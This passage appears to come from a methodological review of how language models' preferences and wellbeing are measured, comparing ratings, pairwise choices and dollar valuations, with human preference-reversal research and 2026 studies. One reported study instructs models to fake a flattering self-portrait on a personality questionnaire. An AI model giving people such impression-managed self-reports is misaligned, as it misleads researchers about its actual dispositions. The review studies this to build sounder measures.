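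The position of the zero can greatly affect which outcomes count as good or bad. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (Ren and colleagues) lists 18 kinds of conversation by fitted utility, from +2.30 for positive personal reflection to −1.63 for attempts to make the model break its rules. Ten of them fall below zero. If the zero were 0.4 lower, about a tenth of the distance between the two extremes, five of the ten would become positive, including tedious tasks. The project's index of how happy models are would also change, because it measures the share of conversations that are not confidently negative.

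### Few values and sensitive wording

A seven-point scale forces ties even when a model uses all of it. If a language model spread the 500 outcomes of *Utility Engineering* evenly over seven ratings, about 14% of the pairs would be tied. If it gave a 5 to 40% of them and a 6 to another 40%, at least 32% of the pairs would be tied. Models do often give identical scores. When Tripathi and colleagues had four models score pairs of responses designed to be equally good, 85% to 93% of the pairs tied. Ties were correct for those responses, but a scale that produces so many may also miss small real differences.

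A finer scale isn't an obvious remedy, given how badly GPT-3.5 Turbo did on the sparsely labelled 0-to-1 scale in Bagdon and colleagues' tweet study. Martorell and Bianchi cite Tagliabue and Dung's finding that a model's answers to a welfare questionnaire change when the questions are reworded without a change of meaning. In the ordered-response model, new wording can move the thresholds without changing the utilities. If all the thresholds move up together, every outcome gets a lower rating but the order stays the same. A researcher who compares tasks rated under different wordings would mistake the shift for a preference.

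People are sensitive to the form of a scale as well. Han and colleagues had crowdworkers judge how positive 100 product reviews were, with ten judgements per review on each scale. On a single seven-step scale, the reliability of one judgement was 0.74, where 1 means that judges agree perfectly. When the researchers split the same seven answers into one question about negative feelings and another about positive ones, reliability fell to 0.60. A slider was as reliable as the seven steps with a single question and somewhat more reliable with the split one.

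### Answers that make a good impression

On a rating scale, a respondent can give the most attractive answer to every question. Psychologists call this socially desirable responding. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, by Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, tests whether comparisons reduce it. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, each played 50 invented people with personalities specified by the researchers. In these roles, the models completed a personality questionnaire twice, once instructed to be honest and once to make the best possible impression.

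The questionnaire had two versions made from the same 60 statements. In one, the model rated how accurately each statement described it, from 1 to 7. In the other, the statements came in 30 pairs, and the model compared the two on a scale from 1 ("the left one is much more accurate") to 7 ("the right one is much more accurate"). The researchers paired statements that were about equally flattering, using desirability ratings from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a nine-point scale. The largest difference in desirability within any pair was 0.18.

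Both versions used ordered-response models for scoring. For pairs, the thresholds apply to the difference between two utilities, so this graded forced choice combines features of a pairwise choice and a rating.

The instruction to impress shifted every model's ratings in the flattering direction on all five personality traits, and all 45 shifts were statistically significant. With the matched pairs, only 4 of the 45 shifts were significant. However, the personalities estimated from the pairs correlated less strongly with the ones the researchers had assigned, although most correlations stayed above 0.5. This may be partly because the pairs provide less data, since 60 statements give 60 ratings but only 30 comparisons.

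The result depends on matching the statements for desirability as much as on the format. If a pair contained one flattering statement and one unflattering one, a model could flatter itself as easily as it can on a rating scale. When the aim is to measure a model's own preferences, matching can also remove the preference under study. If a model avoids helping with a weapon because it objects to harm, the harmless task is both the more desirable answer and the one it prefers, so pairs matched on desirability would never compare it with the weapon task. Matching suits questions such as which of several harmless tasks a model likes best. The faking instruction also makes this a stress test, so it does not show how much models flatter themselves when nobody asks them to.

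### What a self-rating tracks

Even when a model answers honestly, its rating may reflect something other than the state named in the question. Martorell and Bianchi studied eight open-weight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters in 100 ten-turn conversations each. They built probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. Each probe is a direction in the model's internal activations that separates, for instance, replies written in a happy manner from replies written in a sad one. After each turn, they asked the model to rate the probed state from 0 to 9. They read the probe over the model's last reply, before the question, and again just before the model answered.

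The ratings were only weakly related to the earlier probe scores. Over the ten turns, ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the probe scores fell. Where the two had a clear positive association, the earlier probe scores explained on average only 2% of the variation in the ratings, compared with about 14% for scores taken at the moment of answering. Asking for a rating shifted the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and asking about the length of the previous reply also shifted it a great deal. The ratings are not arbitrary, however, because pushing the activations along the probe direction changed them by 0.9 to 2.1 points on average.

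The ratings are not specific either. In 23 of the 32 combinations of model and state, the rating was more strongly associated with the probe for some other state than with the probe for its own. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's wellbeing rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe and 0.10 with the wellbeing probe. A model's rating of itself was also almost as closely related to its rating of the user as to its rating of "the assistant". Larger models distinguished themselves from the user somewhat better, but their ratings did not match the named state any more closely.

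These probes may measure the emotion a text expresses more than any state behind it, and the probe reading taken as the model answers comes from the same computation that produces its rating. Martorell and Bianchi also used only one wording per state and tested compressed versions of models much smaller than frontier systems. Still, their findings are evidence against treating a rating of "7 for happiness" as a measurement of happiness in particular.

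In *Do bots feel bad?*, the philosopher Williams argues that a model could have beliefs about how happy a conversation made it, and report them consistently, without ever having been happy. The model could also track the feelings of a character it is playing, as an actor does.

When a model rates described outcomes, disturbance from the question matters less because the model is evaluating a description and has no earlier state to preserve. Lack of specificity is a bigger concern, since questions about how interesting, pleasant and worthwhile a task is may all draw on one general impression. Three scales would then provide little more information than one. A choice prompt could have the same problem, but Martorell and Bianchi did not test this.

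### Whether ratings or comparisons are more stable

Evidence on stability comes mostly from models that judge texts, and it is mixed. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) had several language models judge how strongly texts support or oppose values such as benevolence. They sampled 10,000 texts per value and compared direct ratings from −10 to 10 with scores derived from rankings, mostly of two texts. They used a Plackett–Luce model to turn the rankings into scores, then rescaled those scores to the same range.

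| Measure | Ratings | Ranking-based scores |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between models for the same text | 12.6 | 2.1 |
| Texts on which models disagree about the sign | 48% | 29% |
| Average change when the prompt is paraphrased | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Agreement with people on which of two texts scores higher | 77.4% | 84.2% |

Some of the advantage of ranking-based scores probably comes from how they are processed. Each one pools several judgements, which makes it less noisy than a single rating. Rescaling may also remove differences in how models use numbers. Han and colleagues describe one human reviewer who gives five stars to any product that is not bad and another who reserves them for products that exceed expectations. Two language models with thresholds this different could rate the same text on opposite sides of zero while agreeing on the order of all the texts. Averaging repeated ratings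 and estimating each model's thresholds separately would make the comparison fairer. However, paraphrasing changed the ratings more than the ranking-based scores even when the model stayed the same, and the ranking-based scores' better agreement with people suggests that they carry more information as well as less noise.

Tripathi and colleagues found that irrelevant features of a response affected ratings less than pairwise choices. They took pairs of responses to everyday requests and recorded which one a judging model preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, while keeping the same content. The rewriting changed the winner in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the two responses directly, but in only 9% when it scored each one separately.

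A coarse scale explains part of this. A rewrite that raises a response's utility from 1 to 1.3 may leave its rating at 6 but can reverse a pairwise choice between near-equals. A scale too coarse to show a real difference between A and B also hides the effect of a confident tone. But another experiment shows that coarseness is not the whole explanation. Tripathi and colleagues compared a response that followed all of its formatting instructions with one that broke one, two or three of them. When they made the faulty response more assertive, pairwise judgements became much less accurate, especially if it broke only one or two instructions. The better response could still be identified from the scores about as well as before.

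The two studies test different weaknesses. Changing the prompt or the judge can shift the whole scale, which affects every rating but cancels out in a comparison. Comparing two options encourages the model to look for any difference between them, even an irrelevant one. Both studies are about judging texts, so it is unknown how far either result applies to a model's own preferences. A researcher could check by describing the address-copying task enthusiastically and seeing whether its rating or its win rate changes more. Ren and colleagues collected ratings and choices over the same experiences, and the two agreed only moderately.

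### Values in dollars

Rating outcomes in dollars seems to solve the problem of unequal steps, since the gap between $100 and $110 is the same as between $200 and $210. Ford and colleagues tested whether values stated in dollars fit a single utility function. Each model received a description of a traveller or tenant and estimated what that person would pay, so the models were not reporting their own preferences.

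The researchers asked for these values in two ways. In an item query, they asked the model for the most the person would pay for an item, such as a particular flight. In an offer-pair query, they gave the model two flights with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them. Suppose a model answers that the person would pay at most $420 for flight x, which costs $360, and at most $380 for flight y, which costs $300. The person would then be $60 better off with flight x and $80 better off with flight y, so in an offer-pair query the model should answer that the price of y would have to rise by $20.

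Ford and colleagues gave six models the same 300 queries about flights, apartments and hotels, asking each model every query 15 times. They divided the queries into nine groups and looked for the set of item values that best fitted all the answers in a group. For five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, no set of values fitted in any group. For Qwen 3.6 27B, none fitted in four of the groups, but it also had the worst fit on hotels, so its answers may just have been too noisy for the test to detect more failures. The typical error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments and 19% to 45% for hotels.

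The largest disagreements were between the two kinds of query. Depending on the model, the offer-pair answer differed significantly from the one implied by the item queries in 42% to 88% of comparisons. The two answers favoured opposite offers, beyond sampling error, in only 2% to 13%. Some direct offer-pair answers also differed from the sum of two steps through an intermediate offer, but these discrepancies were generally smaller.

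Uneven steps cannot explain these failures, because every answer was in dollars. The test assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the person at any price, which is reasonable for a flight but less so for a year's rent. If that holds, the question affects how large the stated values are, but usually not which offer is preferred. People, too, sometimes put a higher price on the option they would not choose.

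## What it means for two formats to agree

In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (2012, first published in 1988), Tversky, Sattath and Slovic explain procedure invariance by comparing preference to weight. A stone has a definite mass, so a pan balance comparing two stones and a spring scale weighing each separately should agree on which is heavier. Pairwise choice is like the balance, and rating is like the spring scale. Standard economic theory assumes that preferences behave like masses, but experiments on people show that they often do not.

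### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets like this one:

- The P bet wins $4 with a probability of 0.99 and otherwise loses $1.
- The $ bet wins $16 with a probability of 0.33 and otherwise loses $2.

The expected values are almost the same, at $3.95 and $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 male students chose one bet from each pair. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket to play each bet. The table pools their answers over six pairs.

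| | Higher price for the P bet | Higher price for the $ bet |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the P bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the $ bet | 3.1% | 45.9% |

The students chose the P bet about half the time, but in five out of six of those cases they then put a higher price on the $ bet. After choosing the $ bet, they priced the P bet higher only 6% of the time.

Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that noise alone cannot explain this. They considered a model in which each person has one true preference and sometimes misreports it. No version of the model reproduces the table exactly, but one comes fairly close. If students nearly always price the bets correctly, truly prefer the $ bet in 90% of cases, and choose between the bets at random, about 44% of answers would combine a chosen P bet with a higher price for the $ bet. Other results are evidence against random choice. In the cases where students reversed,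 they rated the strength of their preference for the chosen bet at an average of 3.1 on a four-step scale. In another experiment, 14 students played the bets for money and went through every choice and price three times, with reminders of their earlier answers. They still chose the P bet and priced the $ bet higher in 32% of cases, compared with 5% for the opposite reversal.

On all three occasions, one of these students chose a bet with a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points. Lichtenstein and Slovic's interview transcript lists the prices he asked for: 400 points each time for the bet he had chosen, and 500, 650 and 550 points for the one he had turned down. Repeating only one of the questions would have confirmed its answer without revealing that the other question gave the opposite preference.

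Their explanation is that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and do not adjust it downwards enough, whereas a choice has no such starting point. An experiment with 49 pairs of bets supports this. The larger the prize in the $ bet relative to the prize in the P bet, the more often people priced the $ bet higher (a correlation of 0.55), but the ratio of the prizes had almost no correlation with their choices (−0.03). The possible losses affected which bet people chose but not which one they priced higher.

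Tversky and colleagues explain such reversals by contingent weighting, in which the weight of each attribute depends on the task. Suppose we ignore the losses and score each bet on its chance of winning and on its prize as a fraction of $16. The P bet scores 0.99 for chance and 0.25 for prize, and the $ bet scores 0.33 and 1. If choices give chance a weight of 0.6 and prize 0.4, the P bet has the higher total, 0.69 to 0.60. If pricing reverses those weights, the $ bet has the higher total, 0.73 to 0.55.

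Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, describes two rules that psychologists have proposed for how the weights shift. Under the compatibility principle, an attribute counts for more when the answer uses the same units, as a bet's dollar prize does when people price the bet in dollars. Under the prominence principle, the most important attribute counts for more in choices than in matching, where people fill in a missing value to make two options equally good. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* found that answers on a rating scale fell between choices and matching, which suggests that people can also weigh attributes differently in ratings than in choices.

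### Side by side or one at a time

When people price a bet, they name an amount instead of picking a bet, and they don't see the other bet. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviews experiments that change only whether people see the options together. In one, people said how much they would pay for a CD player. Player J held 5 discs and had a distortion of 0.003%, while player S held 20 discs and had a distortion of 0.01%. Everyone knew that less distortion was better.

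| What participants knew and saw | Price for J | Price for S |
|---|---|---|
| No range for distortion, both players | $228 | $204 |
| No range for distortion, one player | $212 | $256 |
| Range for distortion, both players | $222 | $186 |
| Range for distortion, one player | $222 | $177 |

Without a second player for comparison, few people can tell whether 0.01% distortion is good, so they judge mostly by the number of discs. Hsee calls this the evaluability hypothesis. The last two rows support it because the reversal disappeared once participants learned that distortion in most players ranges from 0.002% to 0.012%.

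A language model asked to rate only "2,000 hectares of forest survive" could face the same difficulty, while a pairwise prompt with 20,000 hectares as the alternative would make the number meaningful. A study that compares pairwise choices with single ratings therefore changes both the kind of answer and what the model sees. A third condition, in which the model rates both outcomes in one prompt, separates the effects of these two changes. If those ratings match the choices and the single ratings do not, seeing the alternative caused the difference.

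### A distorted preference or a constructed one

On one reading of these experiments, people have a stable preference and the question distorts it. The economist Charles Plott's discovered preference hypothesis holds that people find out what they want through practice and feedback, so their early answers contain mistakes. Braga and Starmer (2005), in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*, examine the related idea that the anomalies are errors in stating preferences, which would leave the standard theory intact. On another reading, people construct a preference while they answer, from whatever the question brings to mind. Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, recounts that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman rejected Plott's argument. *The Synthesis of Preference* takes a middle position, arguing that research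 on constructed preferences went too far and that people also have lasting dispositions.

A reversal alone doesn't show why two formats disagree. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) point out that prices and choices should give the same order only if prices reflect preferences and one process produces both answers, so a mismatch could mean that either assumption is false. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 students who had reversed and pressed them to be consistent. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so after the experimenter showed them how someone could repeatedly trade the two bets with them and take their points each time, and two refused to change anything. The nine who changed an answer behaved as if they were correcting a mistake, but they had also just heard an experimenter argue for consistency. In *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to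 A*, Sunstein (2018) writes that the experiments on joint and separate evaluation leave open whether either is reliable.

If a format distorts a language model's stable preference, better conditions, such as time to reason or information about the range of possible values, should bring the formats closer to one order. If the model instead constructs its answer on the spot, each format may keep its own order however carefully the researcher asks. Averaging over formats can cancel distortions that point in different directions, but if there is no underlying order, the average describes answers that the model doesn't give in any format.

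### Four kinds of agreement

Two formats can agree on the best outcome, on the whole order, or on the relative distances between outcomes. Suppose pairwise choices give the four tasks in the running example their usual utilities. The other rows of the table show three sets of utilities that a second format might produce.

| Source of the utilities | Conversation (A) | Fixing a program (B) | Copying addresses (C) | Insulting user (D) |
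|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Second format, same favourite only | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second format, same order | 2 | 1.8 | 0 | −1 |
| Second format, same relative distances | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

A developer who wants to know which task to offer only needs the formats to agree on the favourite. A claim that the model likes A much more than B requires them to agree on distances. The third row would contradict such a claim, even though its order is perfect. In the last row, every gap is half as large as in the first, but this still counts as agreement because noisier answers shrink the fitted utilities.

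The fourth kind of agreement concerns several models and one trait. A researcher might use the score of task C to measure tolerance of repetitive work, and ask whether two formats put the models in the same order on it. The answer does not show whether the formats agree within any one model. In the following invented example, the scores for each model and format average zero.

| Model | A, pairs | B, pairs | C, pairs | A, ratings | B, ratings | C, ratings |
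|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −1 |
| Y | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Z | 0.5 | −1.5 | 1 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

C's scores from pairs and from ratings have a correlation of exactly 1 across the three models. Yet every model prefers A to B in pairs and B to A in ratings, which changes the favourite task for X and Y. Conversely, if all models share nearly the same utilities, the formats can agree almost perfectly within each model while their correlation across models is close to zero, because the small differences between models are mostly noise.

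### How noise lowers a correlation

Noise makes formats look less alike than they are. Treat each measured score as an underlying score plus random noise, and define a format's reliability as the share of the variance in its scores that comes from the underlying differences between outcomes. If the noise in one format is independent of the noise in the other, it adds to the variance of both sets of scores but not to their covariance. It follows that

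observed correlation = underlying correlation × √(reliability 1 × reliability 2).

The psychologist Charles Spearman published this result in 1904. To take made-up figures, suppose the utilities from two formats correlate at 0.47 and have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7. The square root of 0.8 × 0.7 is about 0.75, so the underlying correlation is about 0.47 / 0.75 = 0.63. With these reliabilities, even two formats with identical underlying scores would correlate at only about 0.75.

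The correction depends on accurate estimates of the reliabilities. Assumed values of 0.5 and 0.4 would turn the same 0.47 into 1.05, which is impossible for a correlation. Repeating a prompt at temperature zero would give near-perfect reliabilities and leave the figure almost unchanged. If the repetitions vary the wording and the order of the options, the reliabilities fall and the corrected figure rises, so the researcher has to decide which kinds of variation count as noise. The correction also assumes that the noise is independent between formats. If a model favours whatever comes first and both formats list the tasks in the same order, the shared bias raises the correlation.

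### One set of utilities for two formats

Correlations treat the fitted utilities as data. A stricter test uses the answers themselves to check whether one set of utilities can explain both formats. Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed it for choice data in 1993. They used the multinomial logit but multiplied the utilities in each data set by its own scale κ, which is smaller when the answers are noisier. Only the ratio of the two scales matters, so the researcher sets the first to 1 and estimates the second. The second must be positive, because a negative scale would allow a format that exactly reversed the order to pass.

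The researcher fits the utilities three times, once to each format alone and once to both together with shared utilities. Let L1, L2 and L12 be the log-likelihoods of these fits. The likelihood-ratio statistic is

2 × (L1 + L2 − L12).

The statistic measures how much worse shared utilities fit than separate ones. With n outcomes, each separate fit estimates n − 1 utilities, because only differences between utilities affect the answers. The joint fit estimates n − 1 utilities and one scale. If the utilities are the same, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. A researcher who finds no significant difference can then test whether the scales are equal too.

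For example, a model might be asked which task in each pair of tasks A, B and C it would prefer and, separately, which it would rather avoid. Suppose the first question gives utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and the second, after reversing the sign, gives 1, 2 and 0. The best-fitting shared utilities are then equal for A and B. With 20 answers to each question for each pair, and frequencies that match the separate utilities exactly, the statistic is 11.8. This exceeds 3.84, the 5% threshold for one degree of freedom, so the test rejects shared utilities. If the second question had instead given 1, 0.5 and 0, shared utilities would have fit perfectly with a scale of one half for that question, and the statistic would have been zero.

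The same approach works for other formats if each has its own formula for the answers. Rankings can use Plackett–Luce, and ratings can use an ordered-response model with its own thresholds. But a rejection can also mean that one of the formulas is wrong. As with the best-first and worst-first rankings, changing the assumed noise can change the predicted probabilities even when the utilities stay the same. With thousands of answers, the test will also reject for differences too small to matter. It therefore helps to plot the two sets of utilities against each other. Shared utilities should fall close to a straight line, and the formats disagree about any outcome far from it.

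### Generalising to other formats

The common-utility test compares particular formats. Often the question is how far a measured profile, meaning one model's scores over all outcomes, would hold up under a format nobody has tried. Generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1960s and early 1970s, answers this by dividing the variance in the scores according to its source. Write V(o) for the variance between outcomes that all formats share, V(of) for the variance that arises because particular outcomes do better in some formats than in others, and V(e) for the variance between repetitions. For a profile averaged over F formats with R repetitions each, the generalisability coefficient is

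G = V(o) / (V(o) + V(of)/F + V(e)/(F · R)).

It estimates the share of variance in the profile that would reappear with new formats and new repetitions. The table shows three ways to allocate 20 measurements per outcome, using invented variances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Design | G |
|---|---|
| One format, 20 repetitions | 0.62 |
| Two formats, 10 repetitions each | 0.76 |
| Four formats, 5 repetitions each | 0.85 |

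In the first design, repeating the study in the same format would give a reliability of 0.99, because V(of) then counts as part of the signal. More repetitions cannot raise G above 0.63. Two such formats would also correlate at 0.63 without noise, so this ceiling can be compared with the corrected correlation in the earlier illustration.

The formula needs scores in a common unit, and it treats the formats used as a random sample of those a researcher might have used. With only two or three formats, the estimate of V(of) is very uncertain. G for a profile of outcomes doesn't measure how consistently the formats rank models on a trait. That needs a separate calculation in which the variance between models replaces V(o).

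### Agreement and validity

Formats can agree and still fail to measure what the researcher cares about. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, use two terms from economists who value public goods by survey. Convergent validity, which comparisons of formats test, means that different measures of the same thing agree. Criterion validity means that stated values match a measure closer to the truth, which for a language model could be its actions. Alexander and Kling warn that a model could pass every test of coherence by applying a rule of thumb, such as recommending a fixed share of income. They add that agreement between two analyses of the same answers is weak evidence. Their two estimates of what a household should pay for cleaner water largely agreed because both came from the same yes/no votes, but asking for a maximum sum could give very different results.

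*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, from June 2026, tests utilities fitted to pairwise choices against behaviour. The researchers first had seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, choose between outcomes in four areas: saving people of various religions, saving people of various nationalities, saving animals, and enacting policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. For a given religion, country or species, utility almost always rose with the number saved.

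The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The researchers paired texts by the same model, one written for an outcome in the top third of that model's own utilities and the other for an outcome in the bottom third. Three language models judged each pair without seeing the promised outcomes. Other comparisons changed the prompt in other ways to check that the models could write better or worse and that the judges would notice.

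| First text's prompt | Second text's prompt | First text wins, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility outcome | Low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal for maximum effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The 95% confidence interval for the first row runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so there may be a small effect, but not one close to that of a direct appeal. Neither larger gaps in utility nor letting the models reason before writing essays reliably helped. High-utility outcomes also did no better than funding for a children's hospital, a charitable outcome used for every model. An appeal for effort easily improved on that baseline, so the models could have written better.

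The researchers conclude that these preferences do not act as incentives, which is a narrower claim than that they have no influence on behaviour. A model may prefer an outcome and still not treat a sponsor's promise of it in a prompt as a reason to write better. Slama and colleagues, whom the paper cites, found that models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Pairwise utilities may therefore be valid for predicting advice but not effort. Agreement with another format would not have changed the result for writing, because if rankings or ratings had produced the same utilities, the researchers would have promised the same outcomes in the same prompts.

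## What happened when the same outcomes went through several formats

In 2026, three groups tested procedure invariance on models' own views by presenting the same items in more than one format. Agreement between formats ranged from almost perfect to none, probably because some prompts changed the question as well as the format.

### Ratings and choices in 5,144 situations

Chetvergov and colleagues built their test, STONIC, from four existing collections of situations in which someone has to decide what to do. Three of the collections contain 5,040 situations in total, with two written responses to each. The fourth, ValuePortrait, has 104 situations with five responses each.

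In the rating prompt, the model sees one response and rates how similar it is to the model's own thoughts, using one of six phrases from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". In the choice prompt, the model sees two responses to the same situation and picks the one closer to what it would do or endorse. Every pair appears in both orders. Chetvergov and colleagues ran each prompt once, at temperature zero, on 35 configurations, each a particular model with fixed settings. Twenty used models trained to follow instructions, and 15 used base models, which have only learned to continue text.

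If a model rates response x above response y, it should also choose x. A pair scores 1 if the model chooses x, 0 if it chooses y, and 0.5 if the two ratings were equal. The researchers averaged these scores within each collection, averaged the four results, and subtracted 0.5, so an effect of zero means that ratings predicted choices no better than chance. The median effect was 0.228 for the ten configurations that met all of their criteria, which is a hit rate of about 73% if each tie counts as half a hit. Across all 17 configurations for which they could compute an effect, the median was 0.197, a hit rate of 70%.

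The hit rate understates agreement if there are many ties. Let t be the share of tied pairs and h the share of the remaining pairs in which the model chooses the response it rated higher. Then

hit rate = (1 − t) · h + t/2.

A hit rate of 0.728 could mean that there were no ties and the ratings predicted 73% of choices. With 30% ties, they would have predicted 83% of the other choices, and with 54% ties, nearly all of them. The hit rate can fall short of 100% even when the same utilities underlie both the ratings and the choices. In the running example, the most likely rating is 6 for both conversation (A) and fixing a program (B), 4 for copying addresses (C) and 3 for the insulting user (D). At temperature zero, that gives five hits and one tie in six pairs, a hit rate of 92%.

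Agreement varied a lot between models. The base version of Granite 3.3 8B had a hit rate of 58%, and two recent Qwen 3.6 models reached 84% and 86%. Median agreement was also lower for ValuePortrait (62%) than for the other collections (72% to 74%). ValuePortrait's responses come from research on how people with different personalities answer, so perhaps no response is clearly better than the rest and their ratings are close together.

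The seven configurations that failed the criteria do not contradict the ten that passed. All seven had a positive effect in every collection, and every effect was statistically significant after correction. What they lacked was usable answers, because Chetvergov and colleagues required at least 80% in each collection. The other 18 configurations, 14 of them base models, gave too few usable answers for any estimate. The problem often affected only one of the formats:

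| Configuration | Usable ratings | Usable choices |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo, instruction-tuned | 5% | 100% |
| Ministral 8B, instruction-tuned | 37% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, base | 0% | 100% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash, instruction-tuned | 100% | 53% |
| Ministral 3 14B, instruction-tuned | 100% | 0% |

A rating had to be exactly one of the six phrases, and a choice had to follow a fixed structure. Rates of exactly 0% suggest that these models got the layout wrong and that the software discarded their answers regardless of content. The figure of ten configurations out of 35 therefore depends heavily on which models can follow both sets of formatting rules.

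### From single responses to a profile of values

Chetvergov and colleagues also tested whether a model's ratings and choices imply similar overall priorities. They used automatic scorers to link each response to the ten basic values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, benevolence and self-direction. For each model, they ranked the ten values once from its ratings and once from its choices. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from −0.38 to 0.95, with a median of 0.73. On average, conformity ranked highest in the ratings and self-direction in the choices, so the top value can differ between formats even when the rankings are broadly similar.

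The models also wrote answers to the situations without seeing any options. Value rankings from these answers correlated less with the ratings (0.44) and with the choices (0.50). Part of the drop may come from the scorer, which found no value in 47% of the free answers. Because so many answers had no detected value, no configuration met the researchers' requirements for claiming that its profiles match.

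In one case from ValuePortrait, GLM-4.7 Flash's preference changed with the format. The model gave its highest rating to a response about personal growth and a support network. When the responses appeared in pairs, it chose a different one in all eight of that response's comparisons (against four opponents, in two orders each). When it answered in its own words, it recommended seeing a divorce lawyer.

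Free answers did predict choices in a more direct test. The researchers paired each model's own answer with the prepared responses and scored each pair 1 if the model chose its own answer in both orders, −1 if it chose the prepared response in both, and 0 if its choice changed with the order. The median score was 0.79 among the 17 configurations that met the criteria for this test, which means the model chose its own answer in both orders in 79% to 90% of comparisons. This doesn't show that the model holds the same values in both formats, because it may have chosen its own answer because the style was familiar or the text fit the situation better than a prepared response.

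STONIC nearly isolates the effect of format, but "similar to your own thoughts" is not quite the same question as "what you would do or endorse". The choice prompt also shows a second response, and the models never rated two responses in one prompt, so the study cannot separate the effect of seeing an alternative from the effect of giving a different kind of answer. It tested only models with downloadable weights, none of them among the strongest available.

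### Comparing experiences and rating them

The Center for AI Safety's study of AI wellbeing used more similar wording across formats. Besides collecting the 1-to-7 happiness ratings described earlier, Ren and colleagues showed models two transcripts at a time, asked "Which one of these experiences made you more happy / less sad?" and fitted Thurstonian utilities to the answers. According to *Do bots feel bad?*, the correlation between the ratings and the utilities averaged 0.47 across 42 models and was higher for more capable models.

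To compare this with STONIC's hit rate, suppose the two sets of scores have a joint normal distribution. A correlation of r then means that both formats put a randomly chosen pair in the same order with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

which is 66% for r = 0.47. Correcting for noise would raise the figure. With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, the values assumed in the earlier illustration, the underlying correlation would be 0.63 and the formats would agree on 72% of pairs.

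Ren and colleagues report that their measures of wellbeing agree more as models scale. A decrease in noise could explain at least part of that trend. Larger models also made more coherent pairwise choices, which suggests that their utilities are less noisy. If the underlying correlation were 0.6 for every model, and the reliability of both measures rose from 0.5 in small models to 0.9 in large ones, the observed correlation would rise from 0.30 to 0.54, even though the preferences behind the two formats were no more alike. Estimating reliability separately for each model would show how much of the trend remains after correcting for noise.

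Ratings may also partly reflect how happy the user seems, since Martorell and Bianchi found that a model's rating of itself partly tracks its rating of the user. If so, a model's ratings will differ from its choices when a happy user sets a dull task.

An experiment by the Center for AI Safety gives stronger evidence of a link between the formats than a correlation does. The center trained texts and images, which it calls euphorics, to win forced choices. These inputs also raised the models' self-ratings and made their replies more positive, although the training used neither measure. The researchers take this as evidence that the measures reflect something shared.

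The measures may share only a response to cheerful content. The text trained on Qwen 2.5 72B lists warm sunlight, fresh bread and a loved one's hand, and states explicitly that the writer is happy. A model whose answers only reflected the mood of its prompt would choose that text and rate it highly. The images look like noise to people, but the models describe them as kittens, smiley faces and a woman holding a laughing baby.

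### Williams's objection

In *Do bots feel bad?*, Williams argues that findings like these do not establish that models have states that function as pleasure or displeasure. The objection is to the evidence as a whole, but it also applies to agreement between formats, because choices and ratings would correlate if something else produced both. A model might prefer some conversations without finding any of them pleasant, much as a person can strongly want something, get it and feel little. It might judge creative work more valuable than spam. The beliefs and role-play mentioned earlier are two more possible sources.

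Williams notes that asking which experience made a model happier presupposes that it can be happy, which may lead the model to role-play a subject with feelings. The rating prompt presupposes this too, so the model could play the same character for both questions and answer them consistently.

Ren and colleagues also tested behaviour by giving models a tool for ending a conversation. Models used it more often in conversations with low fitted utility. Williams considers this a better test, because displeasure should motivate a creature to make something stop. But the relationship was much stronger in some models than in others. Models may have learned which conversations are inappropriate, and that judgement could lead them both to end a conversation and to call it unhappy. Nobody tested the opposite behaviour, such as prolonging a conversation with high utility.

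Evidence from inside the models is mixed. Anthropic researchers whom Williams cites found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses the same internal representations for its own apparent emotions as for those of users and fictional characters. That fits the model having beliefs about emotions at least as well as it fits the model having emotions. Gilg and colleagues found a direction in the activations of Gemma 3 27B that tracks how much the model prefers a task. Pushing the activations along this direction could make the model choose a task it would otherwise have rejected. The intervention had no such effect on a larger Qwen model, and removing the direction from Gemma left its ordinary choices almost unchanged.

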